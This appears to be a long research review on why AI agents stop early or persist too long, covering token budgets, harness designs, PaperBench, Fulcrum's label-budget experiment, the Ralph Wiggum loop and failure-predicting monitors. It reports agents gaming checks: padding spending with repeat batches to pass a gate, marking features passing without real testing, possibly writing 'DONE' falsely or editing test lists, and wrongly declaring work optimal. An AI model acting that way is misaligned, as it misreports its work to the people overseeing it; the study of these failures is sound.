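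Changing the token budget could not have prevented some of the early stops in METR's transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with an offer such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git", although no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of a four-step plan, realised that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it instead of trying another approach. METR expects that prompting agents not to give up early could improve performance moderately.

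A small experiment could test whether early stops explain the flat result. The same model would attempt the same tasks with caps of 8 and 32 million tokens, each with and without a request to continue after it submits. If the larger cap helped only when the agent was asked to continue, METR's comparison would have missed ability that the agents did not use by default.

### Longer reasoning on single questions

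Some of the earliest attempts to stop models from finishing too soon used single questions, without tools or an agent loop. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples, then controlled the length of its reasoning with a method called *budget forcing*. They could make the model stop reasoning and answer by inserting the marker that ends its reasoning. To make it reason for longer, they suppressed that marker whenever the model produced it and added the word "Wait".

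In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and tries to stop. When "Wait" is added to its output, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three. Blocking two of the model's attempts to stop raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 50.0% to 53.3%. More blocking raised the score to 56.7%, but it levelled off at six blocked attempts. Blocking too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The test has only 30 problems, so the full gain was two more correct answers.

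The added word seems to have helped, because when the ending was blocked twice with nothing added, the AIME score stayed at 50.0% and scores on two other tests fell.

A later paper, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), attributes the curve of accuracy against reasoning length mainly, perhaps entirely, to cutting the reasoning short. Lengthening the reasoning gave inconsistent results, as the fourth "Wait" raised the score and the fifth lowered it. A steep curve, including one from a budget sweep for agents, can therefore show how much a model loses under a tight limit without showing that it would gain from working longer than it normally does.

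#### Comparing reasoning at the same length

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) examined whether a lower effort setting makes reasoning more efficient or only ends it sooner. Final scores can't show which, so the researchers let the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b finish multiple-choice questions at low or medium effort, and stopped high-effort reasoning on each question after the same number of tokens.

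The finished low- and medium-effort reasoning gave answers that were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At 512 tokens, most of the advantage of lower effort came from having already finished. When both settings were still reasoning, the differences were smaller and mixed. High effort could reach higher accuracy if given time to finish. Agents may face the same trade-off. If they do, raising the effort setting while keeping a tight token cap could lower an agent's score.

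The study also tested stating a token limit in the prompt for Qwen3-14B. This shortened typical reasoning by 12–17%, but the size of the limit had almost no effect. When the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length on graduate-level science questions rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925. Muennighoff and colleagues had the same problem earlier because their model could not reliably count tokens. Under a tight limit of 512 tokens, a simpler instruction to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer worked better, raising accuracy on a broader set of questions from 59.7% to 63.5%.

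These models received one number at the start and no updates. Claude's countdown updates throughout the run, which may make a limit easier to follow, but neither study tested this.

### What coding agents spend

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Runs on the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, although the most expensive of the four typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Most of the cost came from input tokens, because the agent rereads its growing history at every turn.

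Accuracy rose modestly from the run that used the fewest tokens on a task to the run that used the second fewest, then levelled off. High-token runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files.

Bai and colleagues compared how many tokens runs happened to use and did not vary the cap, so their study doesn't show that a lower cap would improve the results. An agent that gets stuck will use more tokens because it is stuck, and cutting it off would only make it fail with fewer tokens. The study does show that high token use is poor evidence of useful persistence.

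Models also differed in how many extra tokens they used on tasks they failed. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that every model solved with 100 that every model failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed tasks, whereas Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve. GPT-5's small increase could mean that it recognises hopeless tasks sooner, or that it stops after its usual amount of work whatever the task, and token totals can't distinguish these explanations.

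### Choosing a budget

The right token cap depends on the purpose of the test. AISI keeps a low cap of 2.5 million tokens on its narrow cyber tasks so that it can track trends. Without that cap, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. The low cap understates what the models can do, but it makes them comparable. Measuring the limits of a model's ability requires a much higher cap.

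To measure scores at several token caps, the evaluator can start with one set of runs under a very high cap that the agent doesn't know about. The evaluator can then use the logs to calculate the score at each lower cap, counting every run that had not yet succeeded by that point as a failure. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way. This doesn't work if the agent knows its budget, because it might have worked differently with a smaller one. In that case, the evaluator needs separate runs for each budget.

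The next step is to compare the score with how the runs ended. This table shows invented results for 100 runs. The median budget use covers all runs, including those that hit the cap.

| Cap (tokens) | Succeeded | Failed, agent ended the run | Failed at the cap | Median budget use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18 | 12 | 70 | 100% |
| 2 million | 27 | 21 | 52 | 100% |
| 4 million | 36 | 33 | 31 | 53% |
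| 8 million | 42 | 45 | 13 | 26% |
| 16 million | 44 | 53 | 3 | 13% |
| 32 million | 45 | 55 | 0 | 7% |

At 1 million tokens, the cap causes most failures, so the score is a poor measure of the agent's ability. At 4 million, the agent itself ends about half of the failed runs, and at 16 million it ends nearly all of them. Only three runs still hit the cap at 16 million, so raising it further can add at most three points, and this is a sensible place to stop. Beyond that, the share of the budget used keeps falling because the typical run still ends at about 2.1 million tokens. "Making an agent continue after it stops" examines this pattern in real agents.

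The score levels off at this point, but this doesn't establish a limit to the model's ability, because the agent ended 53 unsuccessful runs with budget left and some of those may have been early stops. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve still change with more compute. If agents can end their own runs, that check could pass too early, because scores also level off when agents stop trying.

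The evaluator can vary the effort setting, with the token cap high enough that few runs reach it. Otherwise, higher-effort runs may score worse only because they hit the cap. Anthropic advises against carrying effort settings over from an earlier model, because the same level can produce a different amount of thinking. If the finished product will tell the model its token budget, Anthropic recommends first measuring token use without telling it a budget, then starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of those runs.

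A company that pays for the runs may prefer a lower cap. AISI describes cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular that divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50. Cost per success is high when the cap is so low that hardly any run succeeds. It falls as the cap rises, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that won't recover. The most economical cap is the one with the lowest cost per success, though some tasks may be solvable only with a higher cap.

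Whichever token cap evaluators pick, they should report it with the score, along with how they counted tokens, the effort setting and what the agent knew about its budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 did not state even the token cap.

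## Making an agent continue after it stops

In the invented budget table under "Choosing a budget", the agent itself ended 53 of 100 runs without success at a cap of 16 million tokens, and doubling the cap made almost none of them succeed. The harness affects such runs more than a larger cap does, because it controls what happens when the agent tries to stop. It can refuse the stop, send a *re-prompt* (a message that puts the agent back to work), give the job to a new agent, or compare the work with a list of requirements.

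Suppose an agent has cut a database query's running time from 9 seconds to 4. It has used a fifth of its budget and is about to submit. The table shows what happens next under five designs.

| Design | What happens at the attempted stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No submit tool | The agent has no tool for ending the run. If it replies without a tool call, the harness asks for the next step until time runs out. | An agent that really has finished must carry on and may damage its work |
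| Re-prompt at each stop | The harness saves the 4-second version and tells the agent to improve it | The same agent may simply repeat that nothing is left to do |
| Spending gate | The harness refuses the submission until the agent has spent a set share of its budget | The agent can spend without making progress |
| Fresh agent | The harness ends the session and starts a new agent with the files and a summary | The summary may leave out something important |
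| List of checks | The run continues while any item on the list is open, such as "under 2 seconds on the full data" | The list may be incomplete, or the agent may tick items too easily |

Developers often combine these designs. With any of them, the harness should save every submitted version, because the last one isn't always the best. In the web design part of its March 2026 work, Anthropic had an agent revise each page through 5 to 15 rounds of criticism, and the engineer in charge regularly preferred a middle version to the final one. But stopping early can also miss a new idea. In one run, for the website of a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was polished and predictable, and in the tenth round the agent discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery to walk through.

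### PaperBench

OpenAI published an early test of forced continuation in April 2025, using models that are now several generations old. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents a machine-learning paper, a graphics processor and up to 12 hours to reproduce the paper's results from scratch. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 separate requirements, and an agent's score is the weighted share it meets.

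In the standard harness, BasicAgent, the model could end its own run. To discourage this, the researchers had renamed the submit tool "end task" and told the agent to keep working until the time limit and not to stop until it had replicated every result. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still often finished early, saying either that the replication was complete or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve.

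Models that stopped early usually justified it by claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial replication. The instructions gave this excuse some support by telling the agent that it might not be able to complete everything, that it shouldn't worry about parts it failed to reproduce, and that partial work would earn credit.

The researchers then built IterativeAgent, which had no tool for ending the run. It told the model to take only the next step towards replicating the paper. Whenever the model replied without calling a tool, the harness sent a message saying that plenty of time remained and asking for the next step. The table gives the scores in percent, first under BasicAgent and then under IterativeAgent, and lists the three kinds of requirement separately.

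| Model | Total score | Code written | Code runs as required | Results match the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 → 24.4 | 19.5 → 43.3 | 5.7 → 4.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 → 8.5 | 5.1 → 16.4 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 → 16.1 | 35.4 → 27.5 | 1.8 → 1.1 | 0.7 → 0.9 |

Switching to IterativeAgent helped o1 on all 20 papers and hurt Claude on 14 of them. For the two OpenAI models, the whole gain came from writing more code, which they could already do. They were no better at getting the code to run as the paper required, and o1 still didn't match any results.

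#### Two changes at once

IterativeAgent removed the option to stop and also asked for small steps, so either change could explain o1's gain. Claude seldom stopped early anyway, so removing the option couldn't help it much, and the new prompts may have made it perform worse. Starace and colleagues suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They expect that a version of BasicAgent that only prevented early endings might have let Claude beat o1, but they didn't test one.

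IterativeAgent's system prompt also left out the demand to replicate every result and the reminder to check the script that reproduces them, though the longer task instructions covered both. A test that separates the effect of the option to stop from the effect of the request for small steps needs four harnesses, one for each combination of including or omitting the two, with otherwise identical wording.

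#### The plateau

The researchers also ran o1 for 36 hours in IterativeAgent and graded snapshots of its work on a few of the papers. Its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. People with doctoral training in machine learning started more slowly but overtook it after 24 hours. Tripling the time from 12 to 36 hours raised o1's average over all 20 papers from 24.4% to 26.0%.

If o1 typically earned most of its score in the first hour, most of its improvement from 13.2% with BasicAgent to 24.4% must have come in that hour too. Perhaps BasicAgent let o1 stop after a few minutes, or the small steps improved its early work. In either case, the remaining 11 hours contributed little, although the run would be logged as having used its full time.

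### Fulcrum Research's experiment

In June 2026, Fulcrum Research published a more careful comparison of several prompts and harnesses. The agent had to discover what a hidden judge liked. It wrote a prompt that a second model used to write poems, which the judge then scored. The agent had a fixed budget of these scores, or labels. It chose how many poems to have scored in each batch, studied the results and revised its prompt. At the end it submitted one prompt, and its final score depended on how well that prompt satisfied the judge.

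Claude Opus 4.6 served as both the agent and the judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems. The experiment used five hidden judges with different preferences, and it tested budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. Fulcrum had previously found that agents with a larger budget used more labels but a much smaller share of the budget, which is the pattern shown in the invented budget table.

Fulcrum divides an agent's performance into *efficiency*, the gain per unit of resource, and *propensity*, the amount of the resource that the agent uses before it stops. Roughly,

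total gain = gain per label × labels used.

An agent that gains 0.04 points per 1,000 labels and stops after 3,000 gains 0.12 points. It could gain 0.24 by using 6,000 labels at the same rate, or by learning twice as much from the first 3,000. In practice, the second 3,000 labels usually add less than the first. Separating the number of labels used from the gain per label is useful because either can cause a low score, and a harness that raises one may lower the other.

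#### Prompts

With a budget of 1,000 labels, Fulcrum compared the plain task with three additions to the prompt:

- **Learnability.** The agent reads that it can learn the judge's preferences from the feedback, and that some prompt scores close to perfect, at around 9 on the judge's scale. If its own prompt scores around 4, that is far from the best possible.
- **Strategy.** The agent reads advice to look for substantially different hypotheses, study the best and worst examples, run controlled comparisons, confirm promising findings and keep improving.
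- **Full.** The agent gets both texts.

Fulcrum also tried the learnability text alone on GPT-5.5, and the final score rose from 0.133 to 0.412, a larger increase than with Opus 4.6.

With a limit of 10,000 labels, agents given the full prompt scored higher than agents without it, even though they used fewer labels before finishing. They used about 1.3 times as many tokens and thought more about each batch of results. An evaluator who looked only at the share of labels used would have concluded that the prompt made the agents less persistent.

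The learnability text gives the agent information about the task as well as encouragement, so the GPT-5.5 result doesn't prove that the model had merely lacked confidence. From the text, the agent learns how high the scores go and that a prompt scoring 4 is not near the ceiling, which it would have to find out for itself in ordinary use. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could compare the full text with a version that says only that better scores are possible, without numbers. The evaluator could also try the text on tasks where the agent is already near the ceiling, to see how much effort the agent then wastes.

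Encouragement without such information didn't measurably improve the scores. Fulcrum added a long passage to the system prompt that urged the agent to really try and explained what that means for tasks in general, without mentioning this one. A more elaborate harness, in which a manager agent divided the budget among sub-agents, didn't improve the scores either. Fulcrum mentions both failures only briefly and acknowledges that either approach might have worked with more development.

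#### Harnesses

The main harness comparison used the full prompt and a budget of 10,000 labels.

| Harness | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Work harder" loop | The harness saves each submission and tells the agent to explore, improve and submit again | Most agents declared their options exhausted and stopped using labels |
| Spending gate | The final evaluation unlocks after the agent has used 95% of its labels, and the agent knows this | Nearly full use of the budget, but poor gains from it |
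| Handoff | At each submission, a new agent takes over with the saved prompt, a summary and all the earlier results | Among the two highest scores |
| Aggressive compaction | The harness compacts the history every 40,000 tokens and keeps about the latest 5,000 unchanged | Among the two highest scores |

In 13 of the 15 runs with the "work harder" loop, the agent eventually said that it had reached a plateau or run out of useful ideas. It kept answering the re-prompts but bought no more labels, with more than half of its budget left on average. After more than 60 experiments and 3,400 labels, one agent reported that its prompt was optimal and that every variation was worse or within the noise. Agents in the handoff and compaction runs scored higher on the same tasks, so many of these conclusions were probably wrong, but repeating the request did not make the agents reconsider them. Re-prompts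 have worked better in other settings, such as OPT-BENCH (see "Limiting the harm and waste that persistence brings").

The spending gate failed because agents, late in the run, sent their existing prompts to the judge again in very large batches just to reach the threshold. An agent that has used 3,000 labels and needs 9,500 can get there with 13 batches of 500 poems without testing a new idea. An evaluator who does use a gate should count the different ideas the agent tested, which is harder to inflate than budget use.

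Handoff and compaction both leave the agent with a much shorter history. Handoff with the full prompt roughly doubled the default score at every budget and raised the final score for each of the five judges. The harness changes, especially handoff, also had some effect without the prompt, but they had more effect with it.

One possible reason is that an agent that has written "my current submission is optimal" rereads that sentence on every later turn. A new agent gets the results and whatever the summary says about them, but not the long reasoning that led to the verdict. Another possible reason is that models perform worse as their context window fills, so an agent with a short history has better ideas. Anthropic's resets against context anxiety also removed the earlier reasoning and shortened the context at the same time, so they can't separate these explanations either.

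#### Fresh starts with a small budget

Fulcrum's tests with small budgets offer a little evidence that a harness can help without getting agents to use more labels. With a budget of 1,000 labels, agents already used nearly all of them. Fulcrum told an agent that it had only 200 labels, let it submit, then started a new agent with another 200, and continued for five stages until the real budget was used up. Scores rose although the total number of labels was the same. Frequent compaction also raised scores. With a budget of 100 labels, stages of 10 worked better than stages of 20, which worked better than a single run.

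Fresh starts therefore made agents learn more from each label, but they also made them use about 2.4 times as many tokens. When Fulcrum plotted the scores against tokens, the staged runs improved at about the same rate as the ordinary ones but kept improving for longer. Whether the agents became more efficient or more persistent therefore depends on whether one counts labels or tokens. The extra tokens are well worth buying if each label is a laboratory measurement that costs $100, but if labels are free and tokens are the main cost, the user is paying for a longer run.

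The staged runs also gave the agents a false budget. An agent told it has 200 labels may plan its batches more carefully than one told it has 1,000, regardless of how long its history is. Compaction helped without a false budget, which suggests that a shorter history helps by itself.

These results all come from one family of tasks, and every harness comparison used Opus 4.6. The agent and the judge were also the same model, which may have made the judge's preferences easier to guess. Fulcrum treats the results as proof that harness changes can have a large effect, but has not yet shown that they carry over to ordinary work. Learning a judge's preferences is also unusually well suited to handoffs, because the results fit in a table and the current best answer is a single prompt. A half-finished redesign of a large program is much harder to summarise in a handoff.

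### The Ralph Wiggum loop

Before Fulcrum's tests, programmers had a similar disagreement about fresh starts, over the Ralph Wiggum loop invented by the developer Geoff Huntley. According to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), Huntley published the method in July 2025. The loop is one line of code that repeatedly gives a coding agent the same file of instructions. Each pass starts a new session, in which the agent can learn about earlier sessions only from the files and version history they left behind. If an agent stops early, the loop immediately starts another, so the work continues.

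The loop has no stopping condition, so it runs until someone interrupts it. In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, Huntley describes giving Claude the single goal of producing a "Gen-Z compiler", with freedom to implement anything it chose. The result was Cursed, a programming language that produces working programs. This shows that a very crude harness can keep agents building for months, but the goal was so open that almost any addition counted as progress.

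With a narrower goal, the loop can keep running after its work stops being useful. Dex reports that Huntley calls this "overbaking" and that it produces strange, unwanted features, such as protection against future quantum computers. The results of Dex's own trials depended heavily on the instructions. In one, he spent about an hour writing coding standards, then left a loop to apply them to some messy interface code. The agent said it had finished six hours later, and feedback from colleagues was mostly positive, but conflicts with other people's changes kept the work from being merged. In another trial, he had one loop write specifications from half a page of notes and a second loop build the program, without reading either the specifications or the code. The program was poor, and the specifications were far from what he wanted.

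Anthropic later released its own version as a plugin for Claude Code. According to *Ralph Loop*, the plugin intercepts Claude's attempt to end the session and feeds the same prompt back in, with the changed files still in place. The user can set a limit on the number of rounds and a completion phrase, such as "DONE". The loop ends when Claude writes the phrase or reaches the limit.

The agent can stop before the limit only by writing the phrase, and nothing in this mechanism checks whether the phrase is true. *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, the plugin's documentation, warns that the harness looks for an exact match, so a user can't define one phrase for success and another for being blocked. An agent that needs a password only a person can supply must either repeat itself until it reaches the limit or falsely write "DONE". The documentation recommends the limit as the main safeguard. If a harness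 also accepted "blocked" with a reason, such an agent could stop honestly, and the evaluator could count these cases separately.

AI Hero's *why the anthropic ralph plugin sucks* objects that the plugin keeps every round in one session, whereas the original loop starts each round with an empty context window. Dex agrees, and says the point was to "carve off small bits of work into independent context windows", never to run forever. Neither supports the objection with measurements.

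Fulcrum's experiment comes closest to testing this. Its "work harder" loop sent the same agent back to work with its history intact, much as the plugin does, while its handoff started a new agent on the existing files, as Huntley's loop does. The handoff did much better. The setups don't match exactly, because Fulcrum's new agents also got a written summary and the plugin repeats the original task instead of asking for more effort. Still, the result is a reason to check long plugin runs for rounds in which the agent changes nothing and only reports that it has finished.

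### A list that the work must pass

An agent that takes over a project partway through can stop too early because it has to judge from the existing code how much is missing. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4.5's attempts to build a copy of the claude.ai website from a short request. At first the agent tried to build everything at once, ran out of context and left a half-finished feature with no notes. Later in the project, a new agent would see that much of the site existed and declare the job done.

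Anthropic's solution, published in November 2025, was to write down what "done" means before any agent builds anything. It works like this:

1. In the first session, an agent expands the request into a list of features and marks all of them as failing. For the website, the list had more than 200 entries. The agent also writes a script that starts the site, a file for progress notes and a first entry in the version history.
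2. Each later session begins with the notes, the version history and the feature list. The agent starts the site and checks that basic functions, such as sending a message, still work.
3. It chooses the most important feature that is still failing and works on that one only.
4. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would, and marks it as passing only after careful testing.
5. It saves the code with a description of the change and updates the notes for the next session.

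One entry on the list is a requirement that the "New Chat" button create a fresh conversation. The entry includes five steps for checking this, from opening the main page to finding the new conversation in the sidebar, and a "passes" field set to false. The agents may change only this field. The prompt includes a strongly worded instruction that removing or editing a test is unacceptable.

If 150 of the 200 features pass, a new agent can see that 50 are left instead of judging whether the site looks finished, and the harness can count them too. The list also splits a job that is too large for one session into pieces that each fit in one, which Anthropic found critical for stopping the agent from attempting too much at once.

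An agent can still finish early by changing the list. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. AI Engineer (2026), which organises developer conferences, points out in its account of the method that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. A harness could prevent them by keeping the list outside the agent's workspace and accepting changes only to the "passes" field.

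A more serious weakness is that the agent judges its own work. Anthropic found that Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. Claude ran tests on parts of the code or sent requests to the server, but missed that the feature didn't work for the user. Anthropic reports that giving Claude a browser to test with improved the results dramatically, but publishes no figures. Even with the browser, Claude couldn't detect some bugs. For example, it couldn't see the browser's built-in alert windows through its tools, and features that used them tended to have more bugs.

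In the harness from March 2026, Anthropic gave this job to the separate testing agent. The builder and the tester also had to agree on what counted as "done" for each stage before the builder wrote any code. The builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it, and the tester raised objections until they agreed. They settled on 27 criteria for the level-editor stage of the game-making program. The tester then graded the stage on four qualities, including functionality and code quality, and the work went back if any grade fell below the threshold.

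A builder can pass every check and still stop too early by the user's standard if a requirement was never on the list. When Anthropic left out the planning agent, which expanded the user's short request into a full specification, the builder took on a smaller job and produced a program with fewer features. Anthropic therefore kept the planner when it moved to Claude Opus 4.6, although it stopped dividing the work into stages and had the tester check the program once at the end.

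Anthropic first tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which removed parts had mattered, so Anthropic then removed one part at a time. The same procedure suits anyone who has inherited a harness with a loop, a checklist and a handoff, since a new model may need only one of them.

A list can keep an agent from stopping, but it won't help the agent do work it isn't capable of. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, most runs failed to recover even without premature stops. An agent that can't fix the last 50 features will work on them until the budget runs out, so the harness also needs a rule for giving up on a feature. For example, the agent could mark a feature as unresolved and move on after three substantially different attempts fail.

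### Re-prompts that reveal the grade

Evaluators can easily inflate an agent's score accidentally by re-prompting it only when its answer is wrong. Suppose the harness runs hidden tests on each submission, ends the run if they pass, and sends "Please keep working on the task" if they fail. This saves money by avoiding more work on correct answers, but it also lets the agent infer from the message that its answer is wrong.

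If a harness re-prompts an agent only after a wrong answer, the re-prompt reveals that the answer was wrong, which can inflate the agent's score. For example, an agent that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options gets 25% right. If it rules out each wrong option and guesses again, its score rises to 50% after one re-prompt, 75% after two and 100% after three. The fourfold increase looks like an effect of persistence, although the agent has learned nothing about the subject.

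The leak doesn't have to be complete. Suppose the agent thinks its answer is right with probability *c*. The harness re-prompts after every wrong answer, and after a share *r* of the right ones. An agent that knows this rule and receives a re-prompt should lower its confidence to

*c* × *r* ÷ (*c* × *r* + 1 − *c*).

If the harness re-prompts every agent, *r* is 1 and the confidence stays at *c*, so the message contains no information about the grade. If it re-prompts only failures, *r* is 0 and the confidence falls to zero. If the grader rejects a quarter of the right answers, *r* is 0.25, and an agent that was 80% sure should be 50% sure after a re-prompt. Agents don't usually know which rule the harness uses, but a model that has seen many tests might well guess it, especially after a second or third re-prompt.

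Re-prompting only failures also hides the damage that re-prompting can do. An agent sometimes spoils a correct answer when it goes back to it, which can't happen if the run ends at the first success. The table uses invented numbers to compare the two rules on 100 tasks.

| | Re-prompt failures only | Re-prompt every submission |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first submission | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 15 | 12 |
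| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 6 |
| Right at the end | 55 | 46 |

The apparent gain is 15 points under the first rule and 6 under the second. A user who doesn't know the right answers could get only the smaller gain.

PaperBench avoided this mistake by sending its continue message whenever the model replied without a tool call, regardless of how good the work was. Fulcrum's loop likewise intercepted every submission. Its agents did see scores from the judge during the run, but those scores were part of the task, and agents in every condition could get them in exchange for labels.

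The simplest safe design is to fix the number of re-prompts in advance, send the same message each time, and grade the last submission. The evaluator should also grade the first submission and report how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Grading the best of all submissions, as McFadyen and colleagues did, again relies on hidden knowledge, because someone has to know which submission was right. This method is reasonable for estimating what a model can reach, but not what a user would receive.

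Even a message that goes to everyone can sound like a verdict. "Are you sure?" may lead an agent to abandon a correct answer because it assumes that nobody would ask otherwise. The message can prevent this by stating the rule:

> You will get this message after every first submission, whether or not the submission is correct. Check your work against the requirements. Improve it if you can. Otherwise, submit it again unchanged.

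The last sentence matters most on tasks with a single right answer. On open-ended tasks, such as making a program as fast as possible, the agent nearly always has something left to try, so the evaluator may prefer to leave that sentence out.

Re-prompting an agent only after it fails is legitimate in an evaluation if the finished product will have the same check. For example, if a coding product's harness re-prompts the agent until the project's own tests pass, an evaluation of that product should do the same. The evaluator then needs a second set of tests for the final grade, which neither the agent nor the harness uses during the run. Otherwise the result measures how the agent performs with a grader that its users won't have.

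## Limiting the harm and waste that persistence brings

Completion instructions and re-prompts keep an agent working whether or not the work can succeed. A persistent agent may spend hours on a task that has no solution, or finish a task in a way its user did not allow. A developer who makes an agent more persistent therefore has to check that it still stops when it should.

### When stopping is right

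An agent should stop if the task is impossible with the tools and information it may use. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, give the example of an agent asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. More searching won't produce the other six, so the agent should report that it can't complete the task.

It should also stop if success is possible but too unlikely to justify the cost. Continuing is worthwhile only if

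chance of success × value of success > cost of continuing.

If spending another $5 on tokens might complete a job worth $50, the agent should continue when the chance of success is above 10%. The money it has already spent shouldn't affect the decision, because stopping won't bring it back.

This calculation doesn't apply when finishing would break a rule. An agent that lacks a required approval should leave that step undone, even if it is certain it could do it. In each of these cases, the agent should finish any other part of the task that is allowed and worth doing before it stops.

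### Recognising failure too late

*BAGEN*, published in June 2026, tested whether agents notice in time that a run is going to fail. Five models worked in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software repair and warehouse management. The researchers recorded each run, then replayed it to the same model turn by turn. After each turn, the model had to estimate how much more budget it needed to finish, or declare that it could no longer finish within budget.

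The models predicted failure late. In runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, they underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it.

The savings from ending a run as soon as the model declared it impossible varied widely between models.

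| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, share of estimates in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 2.2% |

One false alarm is enough to end a run, so even a low false alarm rate becomes a substantial risk over a long run. With an independent 2% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 checks, the harness would end about a third of the runs that would have succeeded. False alarms probably cluster in the same runs, though, and the success rate in *BAGEN* fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. The risk also depends on the task. No model raised a false alarm in 512 estimates for software repair, while the rate in the warehouse task ranged from 3.9% to 14.8%.

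These savings come from replayed logs, so no agent actually stopped. The models ran with reasoning set to low or turned off, and the puzzle and search tasks had caps of only 2,500 and 3,500 tokens. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current agent would judge its chances several hours into a run.

### Paying for a monitor

A separate model can watch the run and decide when to end it, but the monitoring costs money too. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, measured the cost per solved task:

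(cost of running the agent + cost of monitoring) ÷ number of tasks solved.

Early stopping lowers this figure only if the work it avoids outweighs the monitoring and the lost successes combined. Liang and colleagues trained small models to predict failure from an agent's last three actions and their results. They set the stopping threshold using the highest failure score in each successful run, because a single false alarm ends the run.

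On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor kept 99% of the successful runs and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%, but it caught only 5% of the failures. On part of the harder SWE-bench Pro, it lowered the cost per solved task by 24% for GPT-5.6 Luna but ended 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, those figures were 31% and 8%. A company that can retry the lost tasks may accept these losses, but an evaluator measuring what a model can do should not, because the monitor would lower the score.

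Large models were too expensive to use as monitors that predict whether a run will fail. Liang and colleagues tried six on SWE-bench Verified, and all six raised the cost per solved task. Claude Opus 5 predicted failures better than any other monitor, but its checks cost $127 over 425 runs and raised the cost per solved task by about a third.

Anyone with access to a model's internal activations may be able to predict failure sooner. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that predicting failure from the first round of interaction cut generated tokens by up to 60% while keeping 90% of the successful runs.

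### Agents that approve their own spending

A simpler idea is to give the agent a small budget and let it decide whether to ask for more. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes a test of this. Ramp sells software for controlling business spending, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Ramp had GPT-5.4 work on SWE-bench Verified tasks with a budget of 50,000 tokens and a live counter in its prompt. No agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several model families, and the counter did not change token use or success. Ramp also gave the agent a tool for requesting more tokens, which it never used in over 5,000 turns.

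Ramp then forced the agent to decide, at the limit, whether to approve its own extra spending. The agent approved it 97% of the time when the prompt presented approval as the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both choices neutrally. Since the wording alone moved the rate by 18 percentage points, the decisions can't have depended only on the state of the work. A high approval rate isn't wrong in itself, because many of those runs may have warranted more tokens.

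Handing the decision to another model helped little. Ramp collected 100 runs that had reached the limit, half of which would succeed with more tokens. A controller model saw a summary of the work and earned 1 point for approving a run that succeeded, none for approving one that failed, and half a point for denying. It should therefore have approved whenever the chance of success was above 50%. The six controllers were right in 49% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right every time when Ramp told them each run's actual chance of success, so they erred because they estimated that chance poorly.

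The controllers were also easy to sway. GPT-5.4 Mini was right in only 6% of cases when a supposed colleague gave it wrong advice. A developer who lets a model approve spending should at least hide the working agent's opinion of its own progress from the controller.

### Misjudging in both directions

The same model can stop too early on some tasks and persist when it should stop on others. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 used a median of only 21% of its available time, though runs that continued tended to improve. In an experiment in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), it wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of impossible tasks.

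Cheng and colleagues made these tasks out of solvable ones. They had several models solve each original task, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. People checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of those were impossible. The instructions told the models to judge first whether they had the necessary tools, and to stop if they didn't. Of the nine models, GPT-5.5 did best and Qwen3.5-9B did worst, wrongly continuing on 73.9% of the tasks. Depending on the model, continuing used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping.

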